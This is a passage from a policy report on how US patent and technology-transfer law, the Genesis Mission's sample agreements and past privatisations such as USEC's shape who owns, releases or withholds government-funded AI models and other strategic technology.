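- The agency makes an exceptional-circumstances determination, which is a written finding that restricting or removing the recipient's right to title would "better promote" the Bayh-Dole Act's objectives.
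- An agency with authority over foreign intelligence or counter-intelligence finds that it must restrict title to protect the security of that work.
- The agreement is for running an Energy Department facility devoted mainly to nuclear weapons or naval nuclear propulsion, and the invention comes from one of those programmes.

These exceptions change who owns a patent, but they do not forbid anyone to release the invention. They help with withholding only because they let the government decide whether to release it. An agency that took title to a dangerous training method could still license it to a company.

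Under the weapons exception, ownership depends on which programme paid for the work. According to the eCFR's *Use of the standard clauses at § 401.14*, a nonprofit contractor that operates a weapons laboratory has 90 days after disclosing an invention to state whether it came from weapons or naval reactor work. If the contractor misses the deadline, the government gets title, although the contractor can ask for greater rights. If such a laboratory built an AGI model, the government would own the training method when the weapons programme had paid for it, but the contractor could normally elect title when the department's science programme had paid for the same work.

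The intelligence exception involves the least outside scrutiny. Agencies must send copies of their other determinations to the Commerce Department, but not this one.

### What an exceptional-circumstances determination involves

A civilian AGI project would probably have to rely on exceptional circumstances. The Commerce Department has described the criteria as "exacting". The agency must set out the facts and explain specifically how different patent terms would serve the act's objectives better than the standard ones. It gives the recipient a copy of this determination, with notice of the right to appeal, and sends another to Commerce within 30 days of the award. Commerce can recommend corrections but has no veto. The head of the Office of Federal Procurement Policy, which oversees government contracting rules, can bar agencies from using the exception in whole classes of situations. The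 recipient can also petition the US Court of Federal Claims within 60 days of the determination.

Most of the objectives on which an agency must base its argument are about getting inventions used. The objectives listed in the U.S. Code (2012) include commercialisation by American industry, participation by small firms, and free competition. The most useful one for an agency worried about safety is ensuring that the government has enough rights to meet its own needs and protect the public against "nonuse or unreasonable use". The agency could argue that spreading a method for automating cyberattacks would be an unreasonable use, but the recipient could reply that Congress objected to nonuse in the same phrase.

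The closest precedent is from the nuclear field. *Exceptional Circumstances* (Constant 1985), a memorandum from the Energy Department's chief patent lawyer, allowed field offices to reserve title for the government in three areas: nuclear waste, uranium enrichment, and technology that was either classified or "unclassified but sensitive". The last term meant technology covered by a section of the Atomic Energy Act or by a Defense Department directive on withholding technical data. The department has therefore taken ownership of sensitive inventions without first classifying them, but only where another rule already identified them as sensitive. No comparable rule covers general-purpose AI.

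The regulations also limit how long an agency can rely on national security alone. An agency that takes title on that basis must let the recipient elect title unless it classifies the invention within six months of receiving the report of it. The Energy Department can instead prohibit unauthorised dissemination within the same period, if it has legal authority to do so. Contracts supporting naval nuclear propulsion are exempt. If an agency considered a training method too dangerous to publish but left it unclassified so that researchers without security clearances could work on it, the agency would risk losing title after six months.

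### How broad can a determination be?

In June 2021 the Department of Energy (2021) issued a determination covering "any Subject Invention" from its science and energy programmes. The department cited the loss of American manufacturing and competition from China, and argued that it could not limit the determination to particular fields because disruptive technologies are often impossible to predict.

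The determination allows the department to put stricter manufacturing terms in its funding agreements. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Technology Made in China* explains that the department thought the ordinary rule inadequate because it applies only to exclusive licences for use and sale in the United States. The stricter terms require anyone who makes products with a funded invention to do so substantially in the country, unless the department agrees otherwise. Recipients still own their inventions, but the department can take title if they break this requirement. If the owner sells the patent, grants exclusive rights or comes under new control, the transfer has no effect until the department approves it in writing.

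These terms could already apply to AI. If a university invented a training method with the department's science funding, a spin-out that wanted an exclusive licence might need the department's approval, and officials could ask about security when they reviewed the request. However, the terms are meant to keep production in America rather than to prevent a technology from being used. They do not suspend non-exclusive licences, and the department can relax them to promote commercialisation.

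The determination still drew strong opposition. AUTM (2022), an association of technology transfer professionals, predicted that its terms would "dramatically inhibit" the commercialisation of inventions. A determination meant to prevent commercial use would presumably meet even stronger resistance from universities.

As of January 2026, the Department of Energy's *Determination of Exceptional Circumstances (DECs)* listed ten determinations. One covers quantum information science and another cybersecurity, but none is specifically about AI. If the department wrote one for AI, it would have a perverse incentive to base it on economic competitiveness instead of danger, because the six-month limit applies only to determinations based on national security.

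### Refusing a partner or a licensee

An agency that already owns an invention can withhold it much more easily. It can decline to sign a CRADA or turn down a licence application. Under the eCFR's *Licensing of Government-Owned Inventions*, federal inventions "shall be made available for licensing as deemed appropriate in the public interest". The agency decides what is appropriate, even though "shall" sounds like a duty. Applicants must also submit a satisfactory plan for developing or marketing the invention and show that they can carry it out.

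A company can appeal to the head of the agency, or someone the head appoints, if the agency rejects its licence application or changes or ends its licence. A company can also appeal if it objected to an exclusive licence in time and might lose its own chance to commercialise the invention. The Energy Department's rule, reproduced by FindLaw, gives the same rights of appeal.

In all these cases the agency reviews its own decision. At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, the director or a designee decides licensing appeals. NIH's *PHS Appeals of Licensing Decisions* allows a refused applicant to appeal if the technology was "advertised as available". An AI agency that adopted the same wording might avoid appeals by never advertising the invention.

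The company could still sue and argue that the refusal was arbitrary. Courts generally give agencies wide discretion when a statute says they "may" do something, and a company that won would be more likely to get a new decision from the agency than a licence. The appeal procedure covers only inventions that the government owns, so a company could not use it if it had asked for unpatented weights or for a patent belonging to an operating contractor.

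If the agency grants a licence, it will find it harder to keep the invention out of use. The licensee must keep the invention's benefits "reasonably accessible to the public". The agency could therefore terminate the licence of a licensee that withdrew a product because it had become dangerous, but would not have to.

Even if the licence made cybersecurity a condition, the agency would have to give the licensee 30 days to fix a breach or argue against termination before ending the licence, unless the licensee agreed to end it. That procedure suits a company that is late building a factory, but it would do little good after the model's weights had been stolen.

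Technology transfer law gives CRADA results time-limited protection from disclosure, and it lets an agency keep an invention's details secret for a reasonable time while someone files a patent application. Classification, export controls and secrecy orders from the patent office (USPTO) fall outside that law and can restrict a technology for longer.

### When the government can force a licence

March-in rights allow the agency that funded an invention to require the invention's owner or exclusive licensee to license it to a "responsible applicant" on reasonable terms. If either refuses, the agency can grant the licence itself. Before using these rights, the agency must establish one of four grounds. The table shows how they apply to a patented AI training method.

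| Ground for march-in | How it might apply to an AI method | Does an appeal automatically suspend the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| The owner has not taken effective steps towards practical application, and is not expected to do so within a reasonable time | The owner has decided that nobody should use the method | Yes |
| The owner and its licensees do not reasonably satisfy health or safety needs | Hospitals or network defenders need the method and cannot get it | No |
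| They do not reasonably satisfy public-use requirements in federal regulations | A regulation requires the method to be available to the public | Yes |
| An exclusive licensee has not promised to manufacture in the United States, or has broken its promise | The licensee makes its products abroad without a waiver | No |

The first ground is slightly broader than its description in the table. The statutory wording is "has not taken, or is not expected to take", so an agency could act against an owner that had done nothing so far or one that seemed unlikely to do anything in future.

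### If the owner shelves an invention because it is dangerous

Suppose a university uses a federal grant to develop a training method that makes even small models very good at breaking into computer networks. The university patents the method, then decides that nobody should use it. A company asks the funding agency to march in.

The company would have a strong argument under the first ground. The law defines "practical application" of a process as practising it in a way that shows it is in use and that its benefits are "available to the public on reasonable terms". A university that has shelved the method meets neither condition, and the statute makes no exception for owners with good reasons to withhold an invention.

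The university could point out that the definition requires public benefits only "to the extent permitted by law or Government regulations". If export controls prohibited some uses of the method, the university could hardly be at fault for not offering them. But its own ethical judgement or a voluntary safety policy would not count as law.

The university could also train a model with the method and offer hosted access with safeguards. The public would get some of the benefits, while the method and weights stayed with the university. This might be the safest way to satisfy the requirement, but the university would have to use a method it had wanted to leave unused. If it admitted only a few vetted customers, the company could argue that it was not offering reasonable terms.

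The agency could still refuse to act, because section 203 allows it to march in but does not entitle the company to a licence. If it did act, it could insist on an applicant with good security and include safety conditions in the licence. The university's appeals would suspend a decision based on non-use, perhaps until the method was obsolete.

The opposite case, in which the university licenses the method to a reckless company, is worse for safety because the agency could not use march-in rights to stop it. Those rights allow the government to add licensees but not to remove them. Even on health and safety grounds, the agency could only give another company access to an invention that people need, not take a dangerous one off the market. It would have to find that power in the funding agreement or in some other law.

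By the time anyone asked for a march-in, though, the patent would already have made the method public, and an American patent would not deter a foreign intelligence service from using it. A forced licence would mainly give law-abiding companies permission to use a method they could already read about in the patent. The university would have done better to decline title before filing. If the agency then took title and left the method unpatented, march-in rights would not apply, because the university never acquired title. This would work only if the agency agreed that the method was dangerous.

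March-in rights do not cover weights, data or know-how. Drugs present a similar difficulty. GAO's *Intellectual Property* (2026) reports that researchers at the Department of Health and Human Services identified 63 drug products with at least one unexpired patent that disclosed federal funding. Fifty of them also had other patents, which an agency could not license through march-in. A frontier model would probably combine one funded method with many private ones, so a forced licence to the funded method might be of little use to a competitor.

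### Forty-five years without a forced licence

Agencies have received about a dozen march-in requests since 1980 and have declined them all, according to GAO. Most came from people who wanted cheaper drugs or other medical technologies. Several concerned Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug that could cost an uninsured patient $178,000 a year. Three of its patents came from University of California research funded by federal grants. The petitioners argued that a drug at that price was not available on reasonable terms. In March 2023 the Department of Health and Human Services replied that Xtandi was widely available, and that march-in would take too long to be an effective way to lower the price before the patents expired.

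A company that wanted an AI method could expect the same timing problem, since AI methods go out of date much faster than drugs. But the Xtandi decision does not show what an agency would do about an invention that nobody could buy at all. The courts have not interpreted the grounds for marching in either, because no agency has ever done it. Several people told GAO that the power is still useful as leverage to promote commercialisation, so an owner might give in to a request long before any formal proceeding.

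In December 2023 the standards agency NIST published a draft framework that would let agencies consider price under the first two grounds. The draft also mentioned the "other terms" on which the owner offers a product to the public, which could include a rule limiting a model to vetted customers. More than 90% of the 51,762 comments supported the draft, mostly because of drug prices, but all 52 from universities opposed it. As of December 2025, NIST had no timetable for finishing it, partly because agencies disagreed, though the American Institute of Physics noted that the Trump administration had not withdrawn it. The framework would not bind agencies even if NIST finished it.

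The most serious threat so far to use march-in rights was made against Harvard and had little to do with drug prices. On 8 August 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the university's president to announce a review of its federally funded patents and a plan to march in, according to IPWatchdog's *Lutnick Warns Harvard of Plan to March In on Patents* (2025). Higher Ed Dive reports that the patents could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. *March-In Rights Revisited*, a newsletter from the law firm Quarles, reports that Lutnick accused Harvard of missing deadlines for disclosing inventions and electing title, failing to give preference to American industry, and not taking effective steps towards practical application.

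MBHB's *From Technology Transfer to Takings Clause* explains that Lutnick threatened in his letter both to license Harvard's patents to others and to take title to inventions that the university had not disclosed or elected title to on time. The government needs only a missed deadline to take title, but it must prove one of the march-in grounds to force a licence. An administration that wanted an AI method from an unwilling university might therefore first check whether the university had missed a deadline.

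Lutnick would have had procedural difficulties in forcing the licences. An agency must first notify the owner in writing that it is considering march-in and try to resolve the matter informally. Lutnick did not do this, according to JD Supra's *Are University Patents at Risk of Appropriation by the Government?* The statute also gives march-in rights only to the agency that funded the invention, so the Commerce Department could not by itself march in on research that other departments had funded.

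Jones Day (2026), another law firm, wrote that the current administration does not seem to share its predecessor's interest in using march-in rights to influence prices. Robertson (2026) reported on 5 March, in *US GAO march-in rule analysis angers both sides of debate*, that the Commerce Department was still considering whether to use the power for the first time. The outcome of the Harvard dispute remained unconfirmed in late 2026.

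### What Congress could do

Congress could put pressure on an agency without changing the law. Its committees can hold hearings, demand documents, ask officials why the public cannot use a model it paid for, and influence the agency's budget. In its report on the 2013 energy spending bill, the House Appropriations Committee complained that foreign manufacturers were commercialising inventions that American taxpayers had funded. It asked the Energy Department to examine its authority over intellectual property, including under Bayh-Dole. The department issued its first determination to strengthen domestic manufacturing in September 2013, and cited the committee's report in support of a much broader determination in 2021.

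An appropriations committee could press the department in the same way to release an AGI model or to keep it secret, but agencies do not always comply. Mossoff (2024), who opposed using patent law to control prices, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that members of both chambers had written to agencies urging them to lower drug prices by using patents without the owners' permission. No agency had done so.

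New legislation would be more reliable. Congress could forbid an agency to spend money on licensing a model, or require it to release one, as section 50404 of a 2025 budget law does for certain Energy Department models. If Congress ordered a company to hand over its own model weights, the government might have to pay compensation, because courts can treat trade secrets as property.

Congress could also amend section 203 to deal with dangerous inventions. One change would protect an owner from march-in if the funding agency agreed that the owner had shelved the invention for safety reasons. Another would let the agency suspend commercial use of a funded invention that turned out to be dangerous. The second change would be more useful against a careless owner, because the present law lets that owner continue commercial use.

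## How does the Genesis Mission assign and release its AI models?

The Genesis Mission is the nearest thing the United States has to a state AI project. Trump (2025) founded it with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission*, which called for a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order asks for models that help with particular sciences, such as fusion and biotechnology, and does not mention AGI, so the comparison is limited. But the programme has required the Energy Department to decide who owns the weights of a publicly funded model and who may deploy or withhold them. The department's lawyers set out their answers in sample agreements in July 2026.

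### What Congress and the President ordered

Congress acted first, through Section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, a budget law of July 2025. The section appears as a note to the U.S. Code's *Department of Energy artificial intelligence research program* (2021). It gave the Secretary of Energy $150 million to bring national laboratories and American industry together to prepare the department's scientific data for AI. The money was also for "seed efforts" on self-improving models for science and engineering, trained on that data. The models "shall be provided to the scientific community through the American science cloud", a system of government, academic and private cloud computing for research.

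The duty in Section 50404 is firmer than the general one in the Stevenson-Wydler Act, which only requires the government to try to transfer technology where appropriate. Section 50404 leaves out "where appropriate" and makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. The science cloud must by definition comply with other laws, so classification and export controls would still apply.

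The department has more freedom in how it provides the models. Congress did not define "provided" or specify who belongs to the scientific community. The department could arguably satisfy the law by giving vetted researchers hosted access while keeping the weights on computers that it or its partners control. Congress also set no deadline for providing the models, and the duty to provide them has no end date, although the money was available only until the end of September 2026.

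Trump's order put the Secretary in charge of an American Science and Security Platform, which combines supercomputers, scientific data, AI agents and foundation models (general models that users can adapt to many tasks). The Secretary must set up partnerships with outside organisations that have advanced AI, through CRADAs or other agreements. He must also write standard agreements for sharing data and models, and clear policies on ownership, licensing, trade secrets and commercialisation, including for discoveries from experiments that AI directs.

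The same part of the order calls for strict vetting of outside users, uniform cybersecurity standards and compliance with export controls. But the Secretary's annual report to the President must describe partnerships and any commercialisation, and the order does not require a list of the models that the department restricted. Nobody can enforce the order in court, so a company could not use it to demand a model.

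### Partners and money

The Department of Energy signed agreements with companies before it chose any projects under its main funding call. *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* (2025) lists memoranda of understanding with Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and others, including chipmakers and cloud providers. Some of the 24 already had related projects with the department or its laboratories, while others had only expressed interest.

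In February 2026 a consortium began coordinating the partners' work. By July, according to the Department of Energy (2026), its members included all 17 of the department's national laboratories, five nuclear weapons plants and sites, and 41 companies, nonprofits and philanthropic organisations. They had promised more than $800 million in support, including computing, access to AI models, expertise and some direct funding.

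The companies' contributions then grew quickly. Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reports that by October 11 partners had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits. Nvidia promised $1 billion, AMD $500 million and OpenAI $200 million. The total may overlap with the sum announced in July. It is about eight times the $293 million in the department's main funding call, but companies set the prices of their own tools and credits, so the contributions probably cost them less than $2.4 billion.

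Universities and national laboratories lead most of the research. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports 278 awards, of which universities lead 168, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. But companies make up 157 of the 342 participating institutions, more than any other group. One reason is that the department required large teams to include an industry partner, as Wilkinson notes, and encouraged small teams to do so.

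In October the Department of Energy added 12 larger awards worth $159 million and six smaller ones, bringing the first year's total to 297 projects. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) uses the term "Super Intelligence" throughout, but the projects are specialised. For example, one team will simulate a fusion device, and another will design microchips that can survive radiation and extreme cold.

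An AI company can benefit from the programme without leading a project. The award winners will use models and software from industry partners, so a partner can learn how leading scientists use its products and where those products fail. It may also supply the base model for a publicly funded model, which would give it a say in what happens to that model.

### How the agreements fit together

The Department of Energy's sample agreements are starting points for negotiation, so the signed versions may differ. Each award is an other transaction agreement between the department and the organisation that receives the money, with patent and data terms attached. The members of the research team sign a separate project agreement among themselves. If a national laboratory takes part, the department offers two templates for this purpose. The bridge agreement is a short contract under the CRADA statute,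 and the data use agreement contains most of the rules on models.

Laboratories that lead projects need matching terms in their operating contracts. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Contract No. DE-SC0012704 Modification No. 0349* (2026) added these terms on 20 July, attributing them to a direction letter from the department's procurement leadership. Fermilab's *Contractor’s Obligations Regarding Funding Opportunity Announcement DE-FOA-0003612 Genesis Mission* (2026) contains nearly identical text, so the department appears to have issued the terms widely. The terms apply only to work under this funding call. If Brookhaven trained a model with other money, the ordinary terms of its operating contract would determine who controlled the weights.

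All these documents use the term "AI Artifact", which covers a model's architecture and weights along with code, datasets, prompts, outputs and test suites. The partners can therefore assign rights in weights without first settling whether weights are software, data or an invention.

### Who owns the weights

Under the data use agreement, each side owns the artifacts it develops alone, and they jointly own what they develop together. The laboratory's share is also subject to the government's rights under the laboratory's operating contract.

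Many teams will probably fine-tune an existing model, meaning that they train it further on scientific data, because this costs far less than starting from nothing. The template offers three ways to assign the new weights:

- **Option A:** Whoever does the fine-tuning owns the new weights but must follow the licence terms of the original model.
- **Option B:** The laboratory and its partner own the new weights jointly, subject to the licences needed to use the original model.
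- **Option C:** The laboratory owns the architecture and training code, and the partner owns the weights for the particular task. Each gives the other a free licence for government purposes and for the project.

Option C gives the partner the weights, which are the most valuable part, since the architecture and code would be of limited use to the laboratory without them. Option A can leave a laboratory dependent on the company whose model it fine-tuned, even though the option looks better for a laboratory that does its own fine-tuning. The company licenses its existing artifacts only for the project and can revoke that licence. Once the project ends, the laboratory needs a separate agreement to keep using them. The laboratory could therefore own fine-tuned weights that it has no right to run.

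The department has partly anticipated this problem. A team that delivers a model must certify that, to its knowledge, it has enough rights in every component, including any pre-trained model, to deploy the result on the science cloud.

### Who may deploy the model

During the project, each partner may use the project's artifacts for the joint work and for internal, non-commercial research. Before distributing or selling them, a partner must coordinate with the other side and meet the safety and export-control terms, even if it owns the weights. The data use agreement then offers two deployment licences.

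Under the first licence, the outside partner may copy, adapt and distribute the project's artifacts to deploy the models within the United States. The department and the laboratory keep broad rights, but for two years after the project ends, they may share unpublished artifacts outside the government only with support contractors and laboratory operators who sign non-disclosure agreements. A company that negotiated this option would have a two-year head start over any competitor seeking the model from the government.

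The second licence lets the department and the laboratory's operating contractor deploy the models instead. The partner may still use the project's artifacts, but may share them only with its support contractors, who must keep them confidential. This restriction has no time limit. A government that wanted to control a model's release would prefer this arrangement, though it would have to supervise the operating contractor, whose contract requires it to pursue technology transfer.

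The template is less clear about what happens after two years under the first licence. Partners can mark project artifacts as protected for five years, but a deployment licence overrides the marking where the licence expressly provides otherwise. The department could argue that it may distribute a model after two years, while the company could reply that its five-year marking still applies. A team with a valuable model should settle this before signing.

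Both deployment licences are non-exclusive, so neither gives one company a monopoly on the model. They are also "paid-up", meaning the holder owes no further fees. A laboratory that used the first licence would therefore not earn the large royalties that might tempt it to push for release, and most of the commercial gain would go to the company. The laboratory could still charge for its inventions, because the bridge agreement gives the partner an option to negotiate an exclusive licence to them in an agreed field.

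The licences are also irrevocable, which is a serious weakness if a model proves more dangerous than the partners expected. The department could not cancel the deployment licence merely because it had changed its mind about the risk. The agreement's safety and misuse restrictions can outlast the project, though, and the company would still have to obey the law.

### Open or proprietary terms

Under the instructions in the Brookhaven National Laboratory contract, open projects use a bridge agreement without a data use agreement, while other projects, including proprietary ones, need both.

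| Subject | Open projects | Proprietary projects |
|---|---|---|
| Government's rights in delivered data | Unlimited from the start | Unlimited, except that recipients can protect marked data for a period, usually up to five years |
| Weights made with a national laboratory | The partners publish them under an agreed open-source licence when they are finished | The partners choose among the ownership and deployment options |
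| Private transfers to foreign companies | No US-first clause; export controls apply | The department must approve transfers for two years, and indefinitely for countries of concern |
| Testing of dangerous models before release | No specific requirement in the bridge agreement | Red-team testing and a safety assessment |

The open bridge agreement comes closest to a contractual duty to release weights. The partners promise to claim copyright in everything they generate, including the "model weights/parameters", and to license it to the public. The weights would become public even if courts decided that weights cannot be copyrighted.

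Open release is also the default in the data management plan that every recipient must submit before signing. The plan must list the software, datasets and models that the team will release as open source, and give a specific justification for any licence that departs from the Open Source Initiative's definition. That definition does not allow a licence to forbid particular uses, so a team that wanted to ban the use of its model in weapons research would have to explain why.

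### Patents, march-in and American manufacture

The Energy Department has written most of Bayh-Dole's patent rules into the sample agreements. A recipient of any size may keep title to its inventions, so a large AI company would not need the waiver that it would need under an ordinary department contract.

The government receives its usual free licence, which here also expressly covers the use of inventions in the science cloud and the development and "dissemination" of models under section 50404. So a company that patented a training method could not use the patent to stop the department from sharing a model made with that method.

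Both versions of the patent terms contain march-in rights and the strict American manufacturing rule from the department's 2021 determination. A recipient that breaks the manufacturing rule can lose title to every invention it made under the agreement, without compensation.

The manufacturing rule could cover a model if a model counts as a product of the patented method used to train it. The project's own training runs would normally comply, because a separate article requires all project work to take place in the United States unless the department grants a waiver. A company that later used the same method to train a commercial model abroad might violate the rule.

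### Payment for delivery

The sample agreements also tie payment to release. In one version, the department pays for completed milestones: signing the team's agreements, preparing the data, creating the model and closing the project. To complete the model milestone, the team must meet agreed performance targets and provide the model to the scientific community through the science cloud. It must also explain how it will deploy the model in line with section 50404.

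A team that finished training and then decided that its model was too dangerous to share would not have met the milestone as written. The department and the team could amend the terms only by written agreement. Otherwise the team could lose the payment, and the department could end the agreement. The other version has the same delivery requirement in its technical objectives, but the team would have less at stake because the department advances money as the team spends it.

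A team can deliver a model to the science cloud without publishing the weights. Under proprietary terms, the team can mark the model as protected data and still let scientists use it through the cloud. The department has ten business days to accept or reject a milestone. That may be enough to check a model of battery chemistry, but it would be very little time to investigate what an AGI system could do.

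### Safety and security limits

The data use agreement requires a safety assessment and red-team testing, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful results, before the partners release a model that could help someone design a pathogen, make chemical weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Every released model needs documentation of its known risks and recommended safeguards. The partners must also follow a plan based on the government's AI risk management framework, restrict access to sensitive files and report security incidents to each other.

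A model counts as high-risk if its misuse or failure could materially affect safety, critical infrastructure or national security. The partners "may" limit access to such a model or decline to publish it. If they release it, they must add usage restrictions and technical safeguards that match the risk.

These terms give a team good grounds for holding back a model, but a careless team could comply with them and still release one. The partners run the tests themselves, and the template does not require an independent evaluator or set a result that would block release. A company with a two-year head start to protect would be judging the safety of its own product, although the laboratory would share responsibility for the assessment.

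The larger gap is in the open projects. Their bridge agreement has no testing requirement and no rule for high-risk models, because those terms are in the data use agreement, which open projects do not sign. Each partner can review the other's publications and has 30 days to object in writing, but the publishing partner only has to consider the objection. The department can add security and resistance to misuse to a model's performance targets, but that text is optional, so an open project's safeguards may depend on who negotiated the award.

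Classification could also delay or prevent release. The department may review a project's results at any time, even though the awards are for "unclassified, publicly releasable research". Recipients who believe they have produced something that needs classification must send it to the department and restrict access while they wait. If the department does not reply within 30 days of receiving it, or 90 days for certain nuclear information, the agreement no longer requires the recipient to restrict the material, and the team could then publish it.

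Export controls apply to both kinds of project. Under the data use agreement, the partners must get any required government approval before they export a controlled artifact or give a foreign national access to it. The agreement defines a foreign national as anyone without American citizenship, which would include many AI researchers.

Proprietary projects must also deploy in the United States first. For two years after the award ends, a recipient needs the department's written approval to give unpublished data or intellectual property to an organisation under foreign ownership or control. A parallel ban on transfers to organisations tied to countries of concern (currently China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus) has no end date. If a rights holder goes bankrupt and the department sees an unmanageable risk that one of those countries will get the material, all rights and access end immediately.

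The penalties are less suitable for a dangerous model. If a recipient breaks the US-first clause, the department may remove the protective markings from the data it holds and would then be free to publish that data. This would hurt a company that wanted to keep its model secret from competitors, but it would not contain a model that had already gone abroad. The department would have to choose not to spread the model further.

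### The exemption for open-source licences

The US-first clause does not apply to a free, non-exclusive licence to the general public. Suppose an American company and a national laboratory train a model that designs industrial catalysts, and a British-owned chemical company wants a private copy. During the first two years, the team needs the department's written approval to provide one. If the team instead publishes the weights under an open-source licence, the clause requires no approval, and the British company can download them.

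The ban on transfers to countries of concern has a similar exemption, but its wording is narrower. It lists licences of "intellectual property" but omits unpublished data, which the two-year rule includes. A cautious lawyer might therefore worry that the team would breach the ban by uploading unpublished weights, since Chinese companies could then copy them. That argument would be hard to win, because the definition of unpublished data excludes anything the team has already distributed publicly without restrictions.

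The exemption makes sense as commercial policy because a private licence might give a foreign company an advantage over American competitors, whereas open weights are available to those competitors too. Open release can also help scientists check each other's results, and many of the programme's models will probably be harmless. American export rules are generally lenient on published technology for similar reasons.

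This reasoning fails for a model that could help someone make a weapon, because giving American companies the model too does not reduce the danger. An allied company could promise to protect the files, and the department could investigate its security before approving the transfer. The department could not vet millions of anonymous users this way, or recall the weights if it later discovered a problem. The clause thus requires the department's approval for a transfer to one company, which is easier to control, but waives it for a public release, which is irreversible.

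Other checks still apply to an open release from a proprietary project. The partners must agree to it and choose a licence together, so neither can use the exemption alone. They must also test dangerous models, coordinate publication and comply with export controls, but they do most of this checking themselves. Requiring the department to approve the open release of any high-risk model would close this gap, and teams with harmless models could continue to publish without approval.

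### What the programme has released

In August 2026 the department announced a plan to publish model weights. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech深科技 reports in *美国AI4S战略进入实施阶段，能源部牵头打造“创世纪”开放科学大模型* (2026) that the Genesis Open Models Initiative will bring companies, national laboratories and academic institutions together to develop a series of open-weight foundation models for scientific research. The department has named the first model, but it remained unconfirmed whether the public could download its weights by early December.

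The 297 funded projects had produced little evidence by then of how the sample agreements work in practice. The department selected the first teams in July 2026, and whether they continue depends on a review after six months. Most would have had little time to prepare data, let alone train and deliver a model. Nobody yet knows how many partners will choose the company's deployment licence over the government's, or whether a laboratory will ever use the high-risk terms to withhold something.

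The programme's leaders have a reason to want visible results soon. In *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, Zhang (2026) writes that its director, Darío Gil, set out his vision of an "Internet of Science" and rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to the Genesis Mission. A model that scientists across the country can use would help him answer such criticism, while one that the department kept private, even for good reason, would be much harder to show to Congress.

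## What happened when earlier strategic technologies left government hands?

It is too early to tell what companies will do with models built under the Genesis Mission, but older programmes provide decades of evidence on what private owners do with technology that the government considered strategic. The main cases are uranium enrichment, a chipmaking technique, an intelligence agency's database, a battery for power grids, and the nuclear weapons laboratories' work with industry. Each reached outsiders by a different legal route, and each is only partly comparable to the release of an AI model.

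### Uranium enrichment: a government business sold to shareholders

Less than 1 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the form that reactors and bombs need. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for reactor fuel and above 90 per cent for weapons, so the same technology serves both purposes. The Atomic Energy Commission built enrichment plants in Kentucky and Ohio in the 1950s to supply the military, then switched them to making reactor fuel in the 1960s. The congressman who opened the hearing in *Privatization of the U.S. Enrichment Corporation* (House Committee on Commerce, 2000) said that by the early 1990s Congress had concluded that the government should not run an enterprise whose customers were all private.

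The sale required its own legislation, which GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2000) describes. A 1992 law created the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), a government-owned company, to run the uranium enrichment plants and sell their services. A 1996 law allowed its sale, provided that the new company would be viable, keep the plants running and preserve a reliable domestic supply. Getting the best price was secondary to these aims. The government sold USEC on the stock market in July 1998 and received about $1.9 billion, including $500 million that USEC had borrowed. It still owned the plants, which it leased to USEC, and remained responsible for nearly all the clean-up costs from operations before the sale.

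USEC had another job that was hard to reconcile with making a profit. In 1993 the United States had agreed to buy 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from dismantled Russian warheads over 20 years, after Russia diluted it into reactor fuel. The more of this fuel USEC bought as the American buyer, the less its own plants had to produce, and the more each unit of their output cost. The government could have told a public corporation to accept this, but shareholders would expect a return.

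Officials knew about the conflict before the sale. Government Executive (1997) reported in April 1997 that it was one reason for the delay. In June 1998 Joseph Stiglitz, a former chairman of the Council of Economic Advisers, warned publicly that USEC's duty to its shareholders would probably clash with national security. The same month Senator Pete Domenici, who had co-written the 1996 law, asked the White House to reconsider in light of new information. The Treasury filed the sale prospectus three days later.

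Thomas Neff, an MIT researcher who had proposed the Russian purchase, tells that story in the Arms Control Association's *Privatizing U.S. National Security*. He blames Treasury and White House budget officials for overruling their national security colleagues, and notes that more than 60 investment firms stood to profit. A union that represented the plants' workers told the House committee that USEC's financial adviser was due an extra $7.5 million if the sale went ahead. After the sale, the chief executive's base salary rose from $325,000 to $600,000, plus a bonus of about the same amount. The union had opposed the sale, but it based much of its testimony on board transcripts that the government had released under a court order.

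The safeguards proved weak. USEC had promised the Treasury that it would keep both plants open until 2005, but the agreement released it from this promise if its credit rating fell below investment grade. The rating fell below that level in February 2000, just after USEC announced that it would spend more money buying back its own shares. Four months later the company said it would close the Ohio plant. The union accused USEC of engineering its release from the promise.

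A committee of federal agencies was supposed to supervise the Russian purchase. GAO found that the committee kept no minutes, lacked information about USEC's finances and had no plan for replacing the company. These gaps mattered in 1999, when USEC considered resigning as the buyer unless the government paid it $200 million. USEC was still making money on the Russian fuel, though less than it had expected. The Energy Department replied that the company might not need any money, and USEC stayed on without the payment.

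USEC also received the rights to a new laser process for enriching uranium, on which the department had spent more than $1.7 billion. Before the sale, USEC's chief executive told the board that this process would keep the company viable. In June 1999, less than a year after the sale, USEC stopped developing it. A technology that leaves government hands can therefore go unused if its new owner cannot justify the cost.

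The Russian purchase eventually succeeded. World Nuclear News' *Russia completes Megatons to Megawatts work* reports that Russia diluted all 500 tonnes, the equivalent of 20,000 warheads. But Congress had to provide $325 million in 1998 to restart deliveries, after Russia failed to sell the natural uranium it was due under the deal. USEC stopped enriching uranium in Kentucky in 2013, according to the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, and went through bankruptcy in 2014. It emerged as Centrus, which had no working enrichment plant of its own, according to World Nuclear News' *Centrus files first results*.

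USEC resembled a spin-out that sells hosted access to a model. Its customers bought enrichment and never received the machinery, so the sale did not spread the means of making bomb material. USEC failed because it had fifty-year-old plants and too many competitors in a shrinking market, and a spun-out AI company would be unlikely to fail for those reasons. USEC's conflict of interest is more likely to recur, because shareholders would lose income if the government asked the company to delay a dangerous model or reserve computing power for national defence.

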